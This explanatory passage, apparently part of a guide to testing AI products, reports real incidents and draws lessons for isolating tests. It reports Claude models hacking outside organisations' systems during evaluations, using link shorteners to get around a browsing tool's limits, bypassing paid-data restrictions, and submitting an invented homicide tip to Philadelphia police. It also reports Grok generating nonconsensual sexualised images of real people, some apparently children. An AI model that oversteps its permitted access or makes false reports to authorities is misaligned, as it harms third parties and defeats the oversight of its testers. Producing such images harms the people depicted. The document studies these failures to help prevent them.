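In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which roughly 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children is much less precise than the total because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample.

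The people harmed were mostly those in the photographs, who hadn't consented and in many cases didn't use Grok. A trial that measured whether users liked the feature would have missed the harm to them.

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tried Grok some weeks later still obtained sexualised images of people, including when they told it the person hadn't consented.

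Much less is public about testing in this case than in the others. xAI, the company that made Grok, doesn't appear to have published an account of how it tested image editing before release. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. Opening an investigation doesn't prove that X skipped the assessment.

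The misuse was easy to foresee, however. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and in August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had produced a video of Taylor Swift topless, although the user had not asked for nudity. xAI's rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so its testers had a written rule to test against.

The EU has since banned nudification apps. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added it in the same amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

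Developers of image tools in Europe now have a legal reason to test for this fault before release. They need legal advice first, because creating sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even to test a safeguard. A team could start with photographs of consenting adult colleagues and record whether the product accepts the request, stopping it before it generates an image.

### Tests that reached real systems

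A test can cause harm if the model can act outside the test environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have.

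The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with one of its testing partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Finding the incidents was difficult too. Anthropic disclosed three in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also mentions an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Axios refers to a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

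Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour during ordinary tasks: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

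Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder on 18 July. Claude filled in the Philadelphia police's form for tips, claiming to remember somebody near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

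Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

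Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal effects and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. That seems fair for the tip, but largely because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control stopped it. Otherwise, detectives might have wasted time on a false lead or questioned an innocent person.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

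### How to isolate a test

The shop's chatbot is much less likely to hack anyone, but a careless test could refund real orders, email real customers or send a courier to somebody's house. The team could prevent this as follows:

1. Connect the chatbot to a copy of the order system that contains only invented customers.
2. Replace the payment, email and courier services with dummies that record each request and do nothing else.
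3. Block every other network connection with ordinary software that the model can't change.
4. Before each session, run a small program inside the test environment that tries to reach an outside website. If it succeeds, stop and find out why.
5. Stop the session and alert a member of staff whenever the chatbot tries to make a forbidden connection, and read the records the same day.

The fourth step takes a few seconds and might have exposed the mistake behind Anthropic's hacking incidents. When an outside firm runs the test, the contract should name the person who does this check, so that neither side assumes the other has done it.

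Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't remove that access. It may make a mistake more dangerous, because the model may attack real systems with less restraint if the prompt implies that they are simulated.

Instructions are still worth writing well. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, notes Anthropic's view that some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Listing permitted actions is safer than listing forbidden ones, because any action left out by mistake stays off limits. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and monitoring.

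Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found several other configuration mistakes in its test environments that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside those environments.

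Isolation makes tests less realistic. For example, a shopping agent that compares prices across the web can't do its job without web pages. Testers can give it saved copies, which cover most tasks, and use the live web only in a small pilot where the agent can read pages but can't submit anything.

### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Cases | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No test for the fault | GPT-4o, Gemini | Questions designed to reveal flattery; requests where history or the user's wording settles how a person should look |
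| A warning overruled | GPT-4o | Giving expert testers the power to delay a launch |
| A fault in the surrounding software | EchoLeak | Stricter limits on what the assistant could read and where data could go |
| Use at a scale or in a way the company hadn't prepared for | Grok | Trying obvious misuse first, then releasing the feature gradually |
| An uncontained test | Anthropic's evaluations | Blocking network access and checking the block before each test |

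Most of the cases have more than one cause. EchoLeak also depended on the model's difficulty separating instructions from data, and Gemini's users phrased requests in ways that Google's staff apparently hadn't. The Grok entry is the least certain because little is known about what xAI tested.

More test questions would mainly have helped with the first cause. OpenAI already had a useful warning about GPT-4o and needed a rule for acting on it. At Anthropic, more tests in the same faulty environment would have made things worse.

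### Why nobody can count the failures

If OpenAI had listened to its expert testers and quietly dropped the April update, hardly anyone outside the company would have known. Collections of cases tend to miss failures that testing prevented in this way, so they make testing look worse than it is. They also miss faults that nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect.

Incident databases are meant to collect cases systematically. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports, and the AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public. Both are good sources of ideas for tests. The shop could search them for failures of retail chatbots and turn each relevant one into a few questions for its own tests.

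They are much less useful for measuring how often products fail. Suppose 1,000 shops run chatbots and 50 of the chatbots reveal a customer's address. Perhaps ten of those customers notice, and a journalist writes about one case. The database contains one incident, and a reader can't tell from it that 50 of the 1,000 chatbots had the fault.

Even well-documented entries can be incomplete. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers access to three organisations' systems between April and July 2026. It omits the January incident because Anthropic had overlooked it for months. A company with fewer staff, or less interest in looking, might never have found it.

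Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the number of entries doubles in a year, products may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying closer attention. Companies that search their records and publish what they find also appear more often than companies that don't. To compare products fairly, researchers would need every company to report the same kinds of serious failure and the number of conversations or tasks in which each could have happened.
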